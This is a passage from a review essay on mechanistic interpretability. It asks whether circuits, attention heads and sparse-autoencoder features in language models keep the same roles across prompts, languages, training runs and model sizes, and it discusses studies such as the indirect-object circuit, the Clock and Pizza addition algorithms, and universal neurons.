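The average effect does not carry over, but the separate effects do if prompt length is the only difference between the settings that affects the head. If the new prompts are also in another language, the calculation is unjustified until someone tests the head on that language or gives a reason why language makes no difference.

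This is a more exact form of Burnston's advice to find out which changes of context alter a function. For now it is mainly a proposal. Joshi and colleagues suggest that transportability could explain why edits to a model's knowledge often fail when someone rephrases the question, but they leave open whether it could predict such failures before anyone makes the edit.

### The unit as a hypothesis

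All these methods start with a choice of what to test, whether a neuron, a direction, a head or a step in an algorithm. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating that choice as a hypothesis too. Researchers tend to assume that a behaviour is organised at whatever level their method gave a promising result, so Hu and colleagues advise them to check neighbouring levels. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, population activity still carries information about a task after researchers exclude every neuron selective for it, which a study of only the selective neurons would have missed.

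Their other principles separate claims that are easy to confuse. What researchers observe in a network depends on how they measure it. A network may contain information that it does not use, and a part may affect a behaviour without having the role that a researcher assigns to it. In zebra finches, for example, suddenly silencing one brain region stops the birds' song, but permanent damage to the same region disrupts it only temporarily. The immediate effect of silencing therefore reflects disturbance elsewhere in the system as well as the region's own function.

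We can know what each part of a system does without knowing how the parts depend on one another. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, both halves of a motor region hold preparatory activity. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. So either half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which experimenters could not have learned by studying one half alone.

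The last principle is to vary the conditions, see what stays the same, and then reconsider the unit of explanation. Hu and colleagues cite work in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the attention heads that carried it out changed. They also cite a study of sparse autoencoders in which the features were unstable across training runs but occupied reproducible subspaces. In both cases, a slightly higher-level explanation, based on the algorithm or the subspaces, would have outlasted one based on individual heads or features.

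Very abstract descriptions are invariant across networks for uninteresting reasons. "It outputs the name that occurs once" is true of every network that solves the indirect-object task, however it does so. An invariant explains something only if it rules out some ways the network could have worked, and interchange interventions can test that. The hypothesis that GPT-2 small holds a complete sum passed these tests at every layer but excluded almost nothing, whereas the hypothesis that it first adds x and y excluded more and failed on some inputs.

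## Do features and circuits keep their roles from prompt to prompt?

When a prompt changes, a network might use different parts to produce its answer, or use the same parts for different jobs. Either would limit what researchers can conclude from a circuit found on one set of prompts. Many studies check only which parts are involved, because that is easy to count. To show that a part still does the same job, researchers need to predict the result of an intervention from their description of the job, then test that prediction.

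### One set of heads, two tasks

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for both kinds of evidence in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They wanted to answer the criticism that each circuit explains only the task researchers found it on. They point out that if a model solved every task in a different way, a complete set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself.

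They compared the indirect-object task with one about colours. Each prompt in the colour task gives one solved example, then lists three objects of different colours and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 small is poor at this, so they used the larger GPT-2 Medium. They first found the indirect-object circuit again in this model. On the colour task, GPT-2 Medium always answers with one of the three colours, but picks the right one only 49.6% of the time.

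The two circuits begin and end in much the same way but differ in the middle. Early heads detect a repeated word, which is the second "John" in the name task and the object named in the question in the colour task. At the end, mover heads copy a word from the prompt into the output. In between, inhibition heads in the name task steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, while "content gatherer" heads in the colour task pass the mover heads information about which object the question concerns. Merullo and colleagues took the most important 2% of heads for each task, which gave 32 heads in all, and 25 of these (78%) were important for both tasks. The other seven were three inhibition heads and a negative mover head for names, and three content gatherers for colours.

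The best evidence for a stable role comes from the inhibition heads. They were active on colour prompts too, but they attended to the right colour as well as the wrong ones and slightly harmed the result. Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to split their attention between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and no right answer became wrong. The negative mover head writes directly to the output, so changing only the inhibition heads is a more relevant test, and that raised accuracy to 81.5%. The mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the circuit for names.

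The researchers had to know the wrong colours in advance, so the model could not have made this correction by itself. But the experiment shows that the connection from inhibition heads to mover heads works in the same way on two very different kinds of prompt.

Both tasks end by copying a word from the prompt, and Merullo and colleagues chose them because they expected a shared process. They note that a published circuit for comparing numbers in GPT-2 small shares almost nothing with the one for names. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) concludes from their work that reuse can occur, but that researchers should not assume either reuse or its absence in a new setting. In its own experiments, heads chosen on symbolic prompts also had an effect when the prompts were in ordinary language. Both kinds of prompt required a yes or no, however, so the shared heads might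 have handled the answer rather than the reasoning that led to it.

### When both names occur twice

GPT-2 small also does well on prompts that should defeat its circuit's procedure of discarding any name that occurs twice. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) inserted "Mary was happy" before the clause in which John gives something away. Both names then occur twice, so the procedure leaves no name to output. In another version, an extra sentence mentions Mary a third time. The researchers ran 200 prompts of each type through the full model and through the 26-head circuit alone.

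| Prompts | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| "Mary" occurs twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| "Mary" occurs three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test, which replaces everything outside the circuit with average values. In the original prompts only "John" occurs twice, so the circuit includes a connection from the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads but none from a second "Mary". When both names repeat, the isolated circuit therefore gets no signal that "Mary" is repeated, and it suppresses "John" every time. One inhibition head attends about equally to the two repeated names in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" as to "Mary" in the isolated circuit. Nainani and colleagues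 call this "S2 Hacking" (S2 is the second mention of the subject) and describe it as a by-product of the test.

To find out how the full model handles the altered prompts, the researchers looked for new circuits on them. Both new circuits contained all 26 original heads and all 110 original connections, plus 10 or 20 more connections that carry information about the repeated "Mary". These circuits reproduced 76% to 80% of the model's logit difference. In part of the search, the researchers started from the old circuit and added connections, which made them more likely to find reuse. But they also applied path patching to every head in the model and found the same name movers and inhibition heads as before.

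So the heads generalised further than the algorithm Wang and colleagues used to describe them. Nainani and colleagues traced this partly to an early head that attends mostly to whichever name comes first. The model does better when that name is "Mary", although the algorithm does not depend on the order of the names.

### Rewording the task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) repeated this kind of test on a larger scale in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks and tested them on GPT-2 small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The variants changed the wording, the number of items or the kind of content, but not what counted as a right answer. For each pair of related variants, they found a circuit on one and measured its faithfulness on the other. They counted a failure when the first variant's circuit did worse than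 the second variant's own circuit by more than noise in the test data could explain.

| Task | Circuits work in both directions | In one direction | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box and ends with a question about what one of the boxes contains. This task accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect its results. In one model, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. There was no similar drop in sequence completion.

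A one-way result doesn't have to mean that the model uses two unrelated mechanisms. In one of the larger models, a circuit for adding three numbers also covered sums of two, but not the reverse. The simpler task may need only some of the parts. Only the seven pairs that failed in both directions are strong evidence for different mechanisms, and even those circuits shared a fair number of connections. Their median overlap was 0.45, compared with 0.54 for the pairs that worked both ways. (Overlap here is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either.)

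Circuits also differ because researchers find them on limited samples of prompts, so any comparison needs a baseline. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traced circuits in models that grade text, before and after rewording the instructions. In one case the two circuits shared 74.9% of their connections. Circuits from two halves of the original data shared only 65–70%, so the rewording changed the circuit no more than a fresh sample would have. In contrast, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that wording did matter when GPT-2 small had to make verbs agree with their subjects. The circuits for individual prompts fell into two clearly separate groups, depending on the sentence template.

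### The same head with different inputs

A study that records only which heads a circuit contains will miss changes in the messages between them. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced these messages for one prompt at a time. The score that determines how much a head attends from one token to another is

score = xᵀ Ω y,

where x and y are the residual streams at the two tokens and Ω is a matrix made from the head's query and key weights. The researchers split what earlier parts of the network had added to each stream along the directions to which the head is most sensitive, then removed the most influential pieces one by one until the head stopped attending to the chosen token. They call the pieces they had to remove signals.

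On the indirect-object task, the circuits of GPT-2 small fell into two groups, depending on whether the right name came before or after the other one. One name mover head took part in both groups but received very different signals in each. When the right name came second, several earlier heads marked it as the second item in a pair, and the name mover responded to that mark. When it came first, the name mover used vaguer cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed a statistical test of whether the description fitted. Still, the split by name order agrees with what Nainani and colleagues found about the head that favours the first name.

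The name mover copies the name it attends to in both groups, but the explanation of why it attends to that name differs between them. An account that only lists the circuit's heads would therefore look more general than it is.

### Sharing between languages

Translation is a harder test than rewording because almost every token changes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku generalise across very different contexts, including the similarity between languages that Willison describes. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) discuss a single feature with similar breadth in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. Researchers at Anthropic found this feature, for the Golden Gate Bridge, in an earlier Claude model. It was active for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for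 pictures of it. When the researchers made it much stronger than normal, the model claimed to be the bridge.

Franco and colleagues wrote the indirect-object task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, and traced its circuits in mGPT, a multilingual model. The model reused the same heads across languages, but the circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then, within each order, by language. Some signals were therefore common to all four languages and others were specific to one. Spanish and Portuguese prompts mixed more than the rest. The distance between two languages' circuits rose with their grammatical distance (a correlation of 0.83), although four languages give only six pairs to compare.

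### Repair after ablation

The way researchers measure a head can also make it appear to change its role. Ablating a head can trigger self-repair, in which other heads compensate, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rushing and Nanda that found the amount of self-repair varied from input to input.

Suppose that a head adds 2 to the logit difference on each of two prompts (invented figures). On the first prompt, ablating (removing) the head lowers the difference by only 0.6, because other heads compensate for the remaining 1.4. On the second, they compensate for only 0.2, so the difference falls by 1.8. Someone who judged by ablation alone would think that the head contributed three times as much on the second prompt, although it added 2 on both.

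Researchers can partly avoid this by measuring the head's direct contribution to the output, as path patching does. Hu and colleagues also recommend stating in advance what operation a part performs, then using that description to predict where an effect should appear and which quantities should stay the same. Such predictions are useful because a drop in accuracy alone would fit almost any description of the part. Merullo and colleagues made a prediction of this kind about the mover heads.

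### Several routes to one answer

Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models often use several mechanisms at once for the same task, some principled and others little more than memorised associations. The cruder mechanisms can remain after a model learns the better one. Beckmann and Queloz think this affects how far people can trust a model, because a right answer doesn't show which mechanism produced it.

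Lindsey and colleagues found two routes working together when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The other went from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas. Rai and colleagues list other cases from recent work. The effects of several independent mechanisms add up when models recall facts, and three mechanisms interact in entity binding, where earlier researchers had described a single circuit.

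Parallel routes make it hard to tell what a part does by removing it. Suppose the two-step route through Texas adds 2 to the score of the right answer, the shortcut adds 1.5, and the model needs at least 1 to answer correctly (again, the figures are invented). Removing either route alone leaves the answer unchanged. For a less famous city, the shortcut might add nothing, and the model would then answer incorrectly without the two-step route. That route works the same way for both cities, but an experimenter who looked only at the answers would call it unnecessary for one and essential for the other.

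The same study also gives good evidence that features keep their roles. The researchers gave the model a second prompt, about the state containing Oakland, and found features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The California features therefore had the effect on the Dallas prompt that their labels predicted. Some replacements that were not American states had to be activated more strongly, which suggests that they fitted the circuit less well.

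In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet. Features for "rabbit", the final word of the second line, were active at the line break, before the model had written any of that line. The researchers replaced them there with a feature for "green" from a different poem, which changed the likely ending. The same replacement had no effect at any other token, so even within one poem the feature's influence depended on its position.

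### A feature that is silent on "short"

Sparse autoencoders can make a feature seem unreliable even when the network behaves consistently. For example, in feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues studied in 2024, a dictionary entry stays off in some cases that its label clearly covers. The autoencoder's loss function is enough to explain how this can happen.

Suppose a network has a direction s for "starts with S", a direction w for the word "short" and a direction n for the word "snake". All three have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The activation is s + w on "short" and s + n on "snake". A dictionary with separate entries for s and w describes "short" by giving each a strength of 1. With λ = 0.1, the sparsity penalty is 0.1 × (1 + 1) = 0.2.

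A different dictionary keeps the entry for s but replaces w with a combined entry, (s + w)/√2. It can describe "short" with the combined entry alone, at a strength of √2, for a penalty of 0.1 × 1.41 = 0.14. Both dictionaries reproduce the activation exactly, so training favours the second. It only requires an encoder that turns off the entry for s when the word is "short". The encoder direction s − w does this:

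- On "snake", (s − w) · (s + n) = 1, so the entry is active.
- On "short", (s − w) · (s + w) = 1 − 1 = 0, so the entry is off.

A researcher who inspects the entry will see "snake", "sun" and "sand" and reasonably label it "starts with S". The label fails on "short", although the network represents the first letters of "short" and "snake" in the same way. If the researcher ablates the entry to remove first-letter information, that information remains for "short".

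Feature splitting is a milder problem than absorption, which leaves gaps that nobody would expect from the feature's label. A larger dictionary may have one entry for words with a capital S and another for words with a lowercase s, where a smaller dictionary had one entry for both. Each new entry applies in fewer contexts, but together they still cover every case.

### One graph for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues build each attribution graph using corrections and attention patterns from a single run of the model. Lindsey and colleagues call the corrected model "local" because these would be different on another prompt. The graph doesn't show which of its arrows would reappear if the wording changed.

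Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter" of the prompts they tried. They describe their published examples, all successes from that quarter, as a biased sample. They present each example as proof that a mechanism exists in a certain context, but say they cannot guarantee that it operates in others. For example, they found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and could not tell whether the model had failed to plan in the rest or their method had missed the planning.

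Averaging over many prompts, as most methods for finding circuits already do, can extend such results, but it can also hide a mechanism that the model seldom uses. For example, a connection that scores 10 on 5% of prompts and 0 on the rest averages 0.5, so it ranks below one that scores 1 on every prompt.

Averaging can also merge largely unrelated mechanisms, so a circuit can have high faithfulness without being a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed prompts about addition with prompts about the contents of boxes and ran a standard circuit-finding method on the mixture. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as good as the circuits they found on each task alone. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. In the mixed circuit, 15% of the connections came only from the addition circuit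 and 55% only from the box circuit.

Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which connections matter for each, then finding a circuit for every group. They tested this on the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had failed in both directions. The grouping separated the two variants in all seven pairs, and in four of them the resulting circuits clearly divided the prompts between them. Circuits from random groups did so in two. On the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than chance.

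Franco and colleagues also group their single-prompt circuits, and represent each group by the circuit closest on average to the others. Neither method combines attribution graphs like Anthropic's. Franco's circuits explain why heads attend where they do, which an attribution graph takes as given, but they do not trace what caused an MLP layer to send a signal.

### Larger and smaller units

A part may seem unstable because researchers have chosen too small a unit. Li and Subramani tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), using six tasks and five models. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, made either of attention heads and whole MLP layers or of individual neurons. They then measured the share of each circuit made up of parts that appeared in at least half of the circuits for that task.

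Suppose that three prompts have the circuits ABCD, ABCE and ABFG. The parts that appear in at least half of them are A, B and C. These make up three quarters of the first two circuits and half of the third, so the average reuse is

(0.75 + 0.75 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.67.

The median reuse of heads and MLP layers was 88.6% with one method of finding circuits and 78.4% with another. The median reuse of neurons was about 4%.

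The larger units were stable but not very specific to the task. Removing a different task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own, with a difference of 0.7 percentage points by one method and 5.4 by the other. Many of the shared parts were MLP layers that the models need for almost everything. Few neurons recurred, but removing those that did harmed their own task much more than the others. Li and Subramani report preliminary evidence that circuits made of learned features don't combine stability with specificity either. Absorption may be one reason, because it makes features appear and disappear for reasons unrelated to the task.

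Merullo and colleagues compared only attention heads, so the finding about MLP layers does not directly undermine their figure of 78%, but it does show that overlap alone is weak evidence. In Li and Subramani's data, circuits that one method found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while circuits that two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23.

### A stable rule with a variable use

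Another reply is that a part follows the same rule from prompt to prompt and only its use varies. The inhibition heads of GPT-2 Medium fit this description well. They suppress what they attend to in both tasks, but on colour prompts they attend to the wrong things. The name mover that Franco and colleagues studied also follows one rule while the signals that direct it change.

Research on sums in different formats gives some support to the same idea. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes a small core of neurons shared across symbols, code and word problems, and other neurons that are specific to one format. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) found that models used the circuit for numerals more on the word problems they got right than on those they got wrong. This is a correlation, and the circuit had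 no predictive value when researchers identified it from problems the model could not solve.

This reply is more convincing than the appeal to larger units, because Merullo and colleagues tested it by changing how a part was used and observing the predicted effects. But it is incomplete, because a researcher who knows the rule of an inhibition head still can't predict the answer to a colour question without knowing where the head will attend. Merullo and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the information about which object the question concerns reaches the end of the prompt too late for the inhibition heads to use it. Some results also don't fit the reply. When neither of two circuits works on the other's prompts, the model may really be using different parts.

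### The prompts as part of the explanation

Rai and colleagues conclude instead that a circuit should explain a mechanism rather than a task. It would cover the group of prompts that the model processes in the same way, even if people would describe them as several tasks or only part of one. This view is close to contextualism and shares its difficulty of identifying a context without first looking at what the part does. They acknowledge that they have no settled way to assign a new prompt to a group, or to interpret a group that has no obvious description in words.

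Measuring this variation can still be useful. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* proposes that researchers should be more confident in an intervention when circuits from different templates are similar. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) defines a circuit's stability across parts of a task and reports that this stability helps predict whether a model will succeed on longer or differently structured problems. Prompting a model to reason step by step could make its circuits more stable.

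Researchers can't assume they know which changes of wording matter. Franco and colleagues ran the same indirect-object prompts through Pythia-160M, a model about the same size as GPT-2 small. Its circuits grouped by surface wording, such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then", and much less by the order of the names. A list of relevant contexts drawn up for GPT-2 small would have been wrong for Pythia.

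## Do the same features and circuits appear in different models?

The order of the attention heads within a layer is arbitrary. Even if two training runs produced exactly the same set of heads, there would be no reason for the first head in layer 3 to do the same job in both networks. Anyone who claims that a circuit recurs across models therefore has to say in what respect the two circuits match. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which they might:

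- **Functional:** parts of both models do the same job, wherever those parts are.
- **Developmental:** the parts appear at a similar point in training, for instance after the model has seen 2 billion tokens.
- **Positional:** the parts are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- **Relational:** the parts connect to other parts in the same way.
- **Configurational:** the parts occupy a similar region in the space of weights or activations.

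Trott treats a match in function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and the other four kinds of match as further evidence. Biologists similarly classify nerve cells by gene expression, timing and connections as well as by function. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, match in the first four of the five respects across models of various sizes.

Trott tested two of the five on heads that attend to the previous token. He used the Pythia models, which have saved copies from many stages of training. He tested four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds of each. He scored each head by the share of its attention that went to the previous token, averaged across tokens.

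In all four sizes, heads with high scores appeared at around 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. In the larger models, they appeared slightly earlier and reached higher scores. The average correlation between growth curves was 0.99 for seeds of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. Any two curves that start low and rise steeply will correlate, so the shared timing is more informative than these correlations. The heads' positions varied more than their timing. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and the position results also changed when Trott measured attention differently.

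All these models learned from the same data, and attending to the previous word is about the simplest thing an attention head can do. Trott chose an easy case on purpose, since generalisation would be a poor goal for the field if it failed even here. But he measured only where the heads attend, so the study doesn't establish that they serve the same function in each model.

### Shared principles, different choices

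Researchers can work out the whole algorithm a small network uses and compare it between training runs. *A Toy Model of Universality* does this for a family of tasks that includes modular addition. Each task uses a group, which is a set of reversible operations where doing one after another is always equivalent to a single operation in the set. For example, the 120 ways of reordering five cards form a group. The network receives two of these reorderings and must output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

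The networks learned a general version of the rotation algorithm for modular addition:

1. Turn a and b into matrices, ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives the matrix for the combined operation, ρ(ab).
3. Give each candidate answer c the score trace(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)), where c⁻¹ undoes c and the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal.

If c is the correct answer, c⁻¹ undoes the combined operation, so the product is the identity matrix, which has the highest possible trace. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), twice the score in the standard algorithm.

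There are several ways to turn reorderings into matrices, and a network can use any selection of them. The simplest assigns +1 to a reordering that takes an even number of swaps and −1 to one that takes an odd number. Two odd reorderings make an even one, because (−1) × (−1) = 1, so this number alone rules out 60 of the 120 candidates. Choosing among the other 60 requires larger matrices. The most closely studied network used the even-odd number and one set of larger matrices, which together accounted for 84.8% of the variance in its logits. Discarding the rest of the logits reduced the loss by 70%.

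Other networks used the same algorithm with different matrices. The random seed and the training settings affected which matrices they learned, how many, and in what order. The paper distinguishes strong universality, the claim that similarly trained networks learn the same features and circuits, from weak universality, the claim that they share principles but apply them somewhat arbitrarily. Its results support only the weak form. Someone who has understood one of these networks knows what kind of algorithm to look for in the next, but still has to examine that network to find out which matrices it uses.

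### A second way to add

Even the general algorithm can differ between networks trained on the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two networks to add numbers modulo 59. A standard one-layer transformer learned the rotation algorithm, which they call the Clock. A network with constant attention, which could not vary with the input, learned a different algorithm, the Pizza.

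Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle. The Clock adds the two angles, which requires multiplying values from one number by values from the other, and attention makes this possible. The Pizza works inside the circle:

1. Take the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers.
2. Find the midpoint's direction from the centre. It is either half the angle of the sum or exactly opposite.
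3. Double that angle. Both possible directions give the same result, which is the angle of the sum.

The network performs the last two steps implicitly, using absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU neurons. For one frequency, the two algorithms give a candidate answer c these logits:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On an ordinary 12-hour clock face, with 12 written as 0, these pairs all add up to 6:

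| Pair | 3 + 3 | 2 + 4 | 1 + 5 | 0 + 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock's score for the right answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pizza's score for the right answer | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

On a circle of 12 numbers, 0 and 6 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is also the centre, so later steps cannot use it to distinguish a sum of 6 from a sum of 8. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but some are close. The network compensates by using several circles with different frequencies, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the Pizza network's accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles, it was 91.4%, and the Clock network's was 100%.

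Two tests distinguished the algorithms. The first relied on the Pizza averaging its inputs, which means a small change to either number's vector should affect the logits in the same way. The two effects had an average similarity of 99% in the network with constant attention and 33% in the other. In the second, the researchers compared each formula with the logits of the constant-attention network, using one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. Someone who knew only the Clock could have considered 75% a reasonable fit and dismissed the rest as noise. The deviations from the formulas were noise in Nanda's network, but here they came from a different algorithm.

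Zhong and colleagues then trained networks between these two extremes. As they varied the network's width and the strength of its attention, the learned algorithm switched sharply between the two types. Small changes to the settings or the initial weights could change which one a network learned. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel, and others used neither algorithm and arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

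*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues instead that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one procedure. It compares this procedure to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 11 is the only number below 12 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Similarly, each cluster of neurons in these networks favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and the right answer is where the sets overlap. The paper found this pattern in both a Clock network and one of Zhong's Pizza networks.

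The reply is persuasive about what the two algorithms have in common, and the shared description rules out some possibilities, such as a memorised table of sums. But that description leaves out the factor that makes some sums harder than others for the Pizza algorithm. To predict which additions a damaged network would get wrong, a researcher would still need to know which algorithm it had learned.

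### The same neurons after a new start

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for individual neurons that recur across five versions of GPT-2 medium, which had the same design and training data but different random seeds. For every neuron in one version, they found the most similar neuron in each of the others by correlating activations over 100 million tokens.

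With so many neurons to choose from, some will match fairly well by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the search after randomly mixing each layer's neurons, and subtracted the average correlation they found this way from the original one. If a neuron's best matches in the four other versions averaged 0.75 and its best matches among the mixtures averaged 0.20 (invented figures), its excess correlation would be 0.55. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, a threshold they say has no principled basis.

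By this test, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) were universal. The share was similar in Pythia-160M but 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues chose the most favourable conditions they could, so the share would probably be lower between models with different designs or data.

The few neurons that recurred were unusually easy to understand. Some were active for a particular letter of the alphabet (18 of the 26 letters had at least one), some when the previous token contained a comma, and some in medical texts. Others were easier to describe by their effect on the output, such as one that made years between 1700 and 2050 less likely. Neurons that raise the scores of related tokens became more common from about halfway through the network, but neurons that lower such scores were more common near the end. All five versions followed this pattern, so the overall arrangement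 recurred much more reliably than the individual neurons.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next stage. Ablating them significantly increased the loss, so the models depend on them.

The low percentages are weaker evidence against universality than they appear. Olah and colleagues claimed that *features* recur, and under superposition most features are spread over many neurons, so two networks could represent the same features but mix them into their neurons differently. The result does rule out a universal catalogue made up mostly of single neurons.

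### An algorithm that changes hands

Attention heads are larger units, and heads of the same type appear in many models. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced the circuits for four simple tasks, including the indirect-object task. They studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters across 300 billion tokens of training. Name mover heads emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of different sizes, while the models were learning the indirect-object task or just before.

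After that, individual heads gained and lost functions. In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model still did the task as well as before. One of the heads that continue sequences such as "Wednesday, Thursday" weakened near the end of training while another grew stronger.

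To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues first worked out the indirect-object circuit at the end of training. They then measured how far earlier checkpoints relied on each of its steps. Suppose that interrupting the signal from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers lowers the logit difference by 2.1, while interrupting everything that feeds into the name movers lowers it by 3 (invented figures). The step's score is

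2.1 / 3 = 70%.

The real scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. They stayed stable after the circuit had formed, even when the heads carrying out a step changed. Pythia models of other sizes also had high scores, but their components differed somewhat. Pythia-160M's circuit had no duplicate-token heads, unlike those of the larger models, and larger models generally used more components.

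A score of 50% or more means that a step is important, but other routes may also contribute. The researchers started from the types of head that Wang and colleagues had described in GPT-2 small, so they already knew what to look for. They applied the full test to only one task and one family of models, all trained on the same data. They warn that results could differ on harder tasks, which may have many possible solutions.

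Pythia and GPT-2 small share an algorithm if it is described only by its three main steps, from detecting the repeated name to copying the other one. A description that also includes how the negative name movers contribute doesn't fit both. These heads work against the right answer in GPT-2 small, but their counterparts in Pythia help, because they mainly lower the score of the wrong name.

### When only the autoencoder's seed changes

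Training two sparse autoencoders on the same language model can also produce different dictionaries of features, because each autoencoder starts from different random weights. Comparing the two dictionaries tests how reproducible the method is, and only indirectly tests whether different models share features.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders, each with about 32,000 dictionary entries, on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They paired the entries to maximise the overall match, and counted a pair as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the entries were shared. With 131,000 entries on the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

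Some of the unshared entries were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it predicted its activity well. The entry paired with it in the other dictionary was almost unrelated. Even after training nine autoencoders, Paulo and Belrose found that about 35% of an average dictionary's entries appeared in none of the others. They conclude that a dictionary is one useful way of dividing up the activations and shouldn't be taken for the list of features the model really uses.

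Overlap between training runs depends on the type of autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose used a TopK autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries and sets the rest to zero. The older design, with ReLU and a sparsity penalty, gave more overlap. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had reported that its training runs were robust to the choice of seed, although it compared only two. Paulo and Belrose attribute the higher overlap in earlier work partly to smaller dictionaries and the older design.

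Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, because this study used dictionaries half the size and required only the decoder directions to match.

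Removing stable features also did much more harm to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing unstable ones. This was true even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features are active less often. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned fragments of words more than three times as often as descriptions of stable features, which were more likely to mention phrases.

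A feature can fail to reappear even when two autoencoders have found the same structure. Suppose a model represents the days of the week as points around a circle, which takes two dimensions. One autoencoder might cover that plane with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each direction is 60 degrees from its closest match in the other set, so their cosine similarity is 0.5. If features needed a similarity of at least 0.7 to count as shared, none of these would, although both sets describe the same plane.

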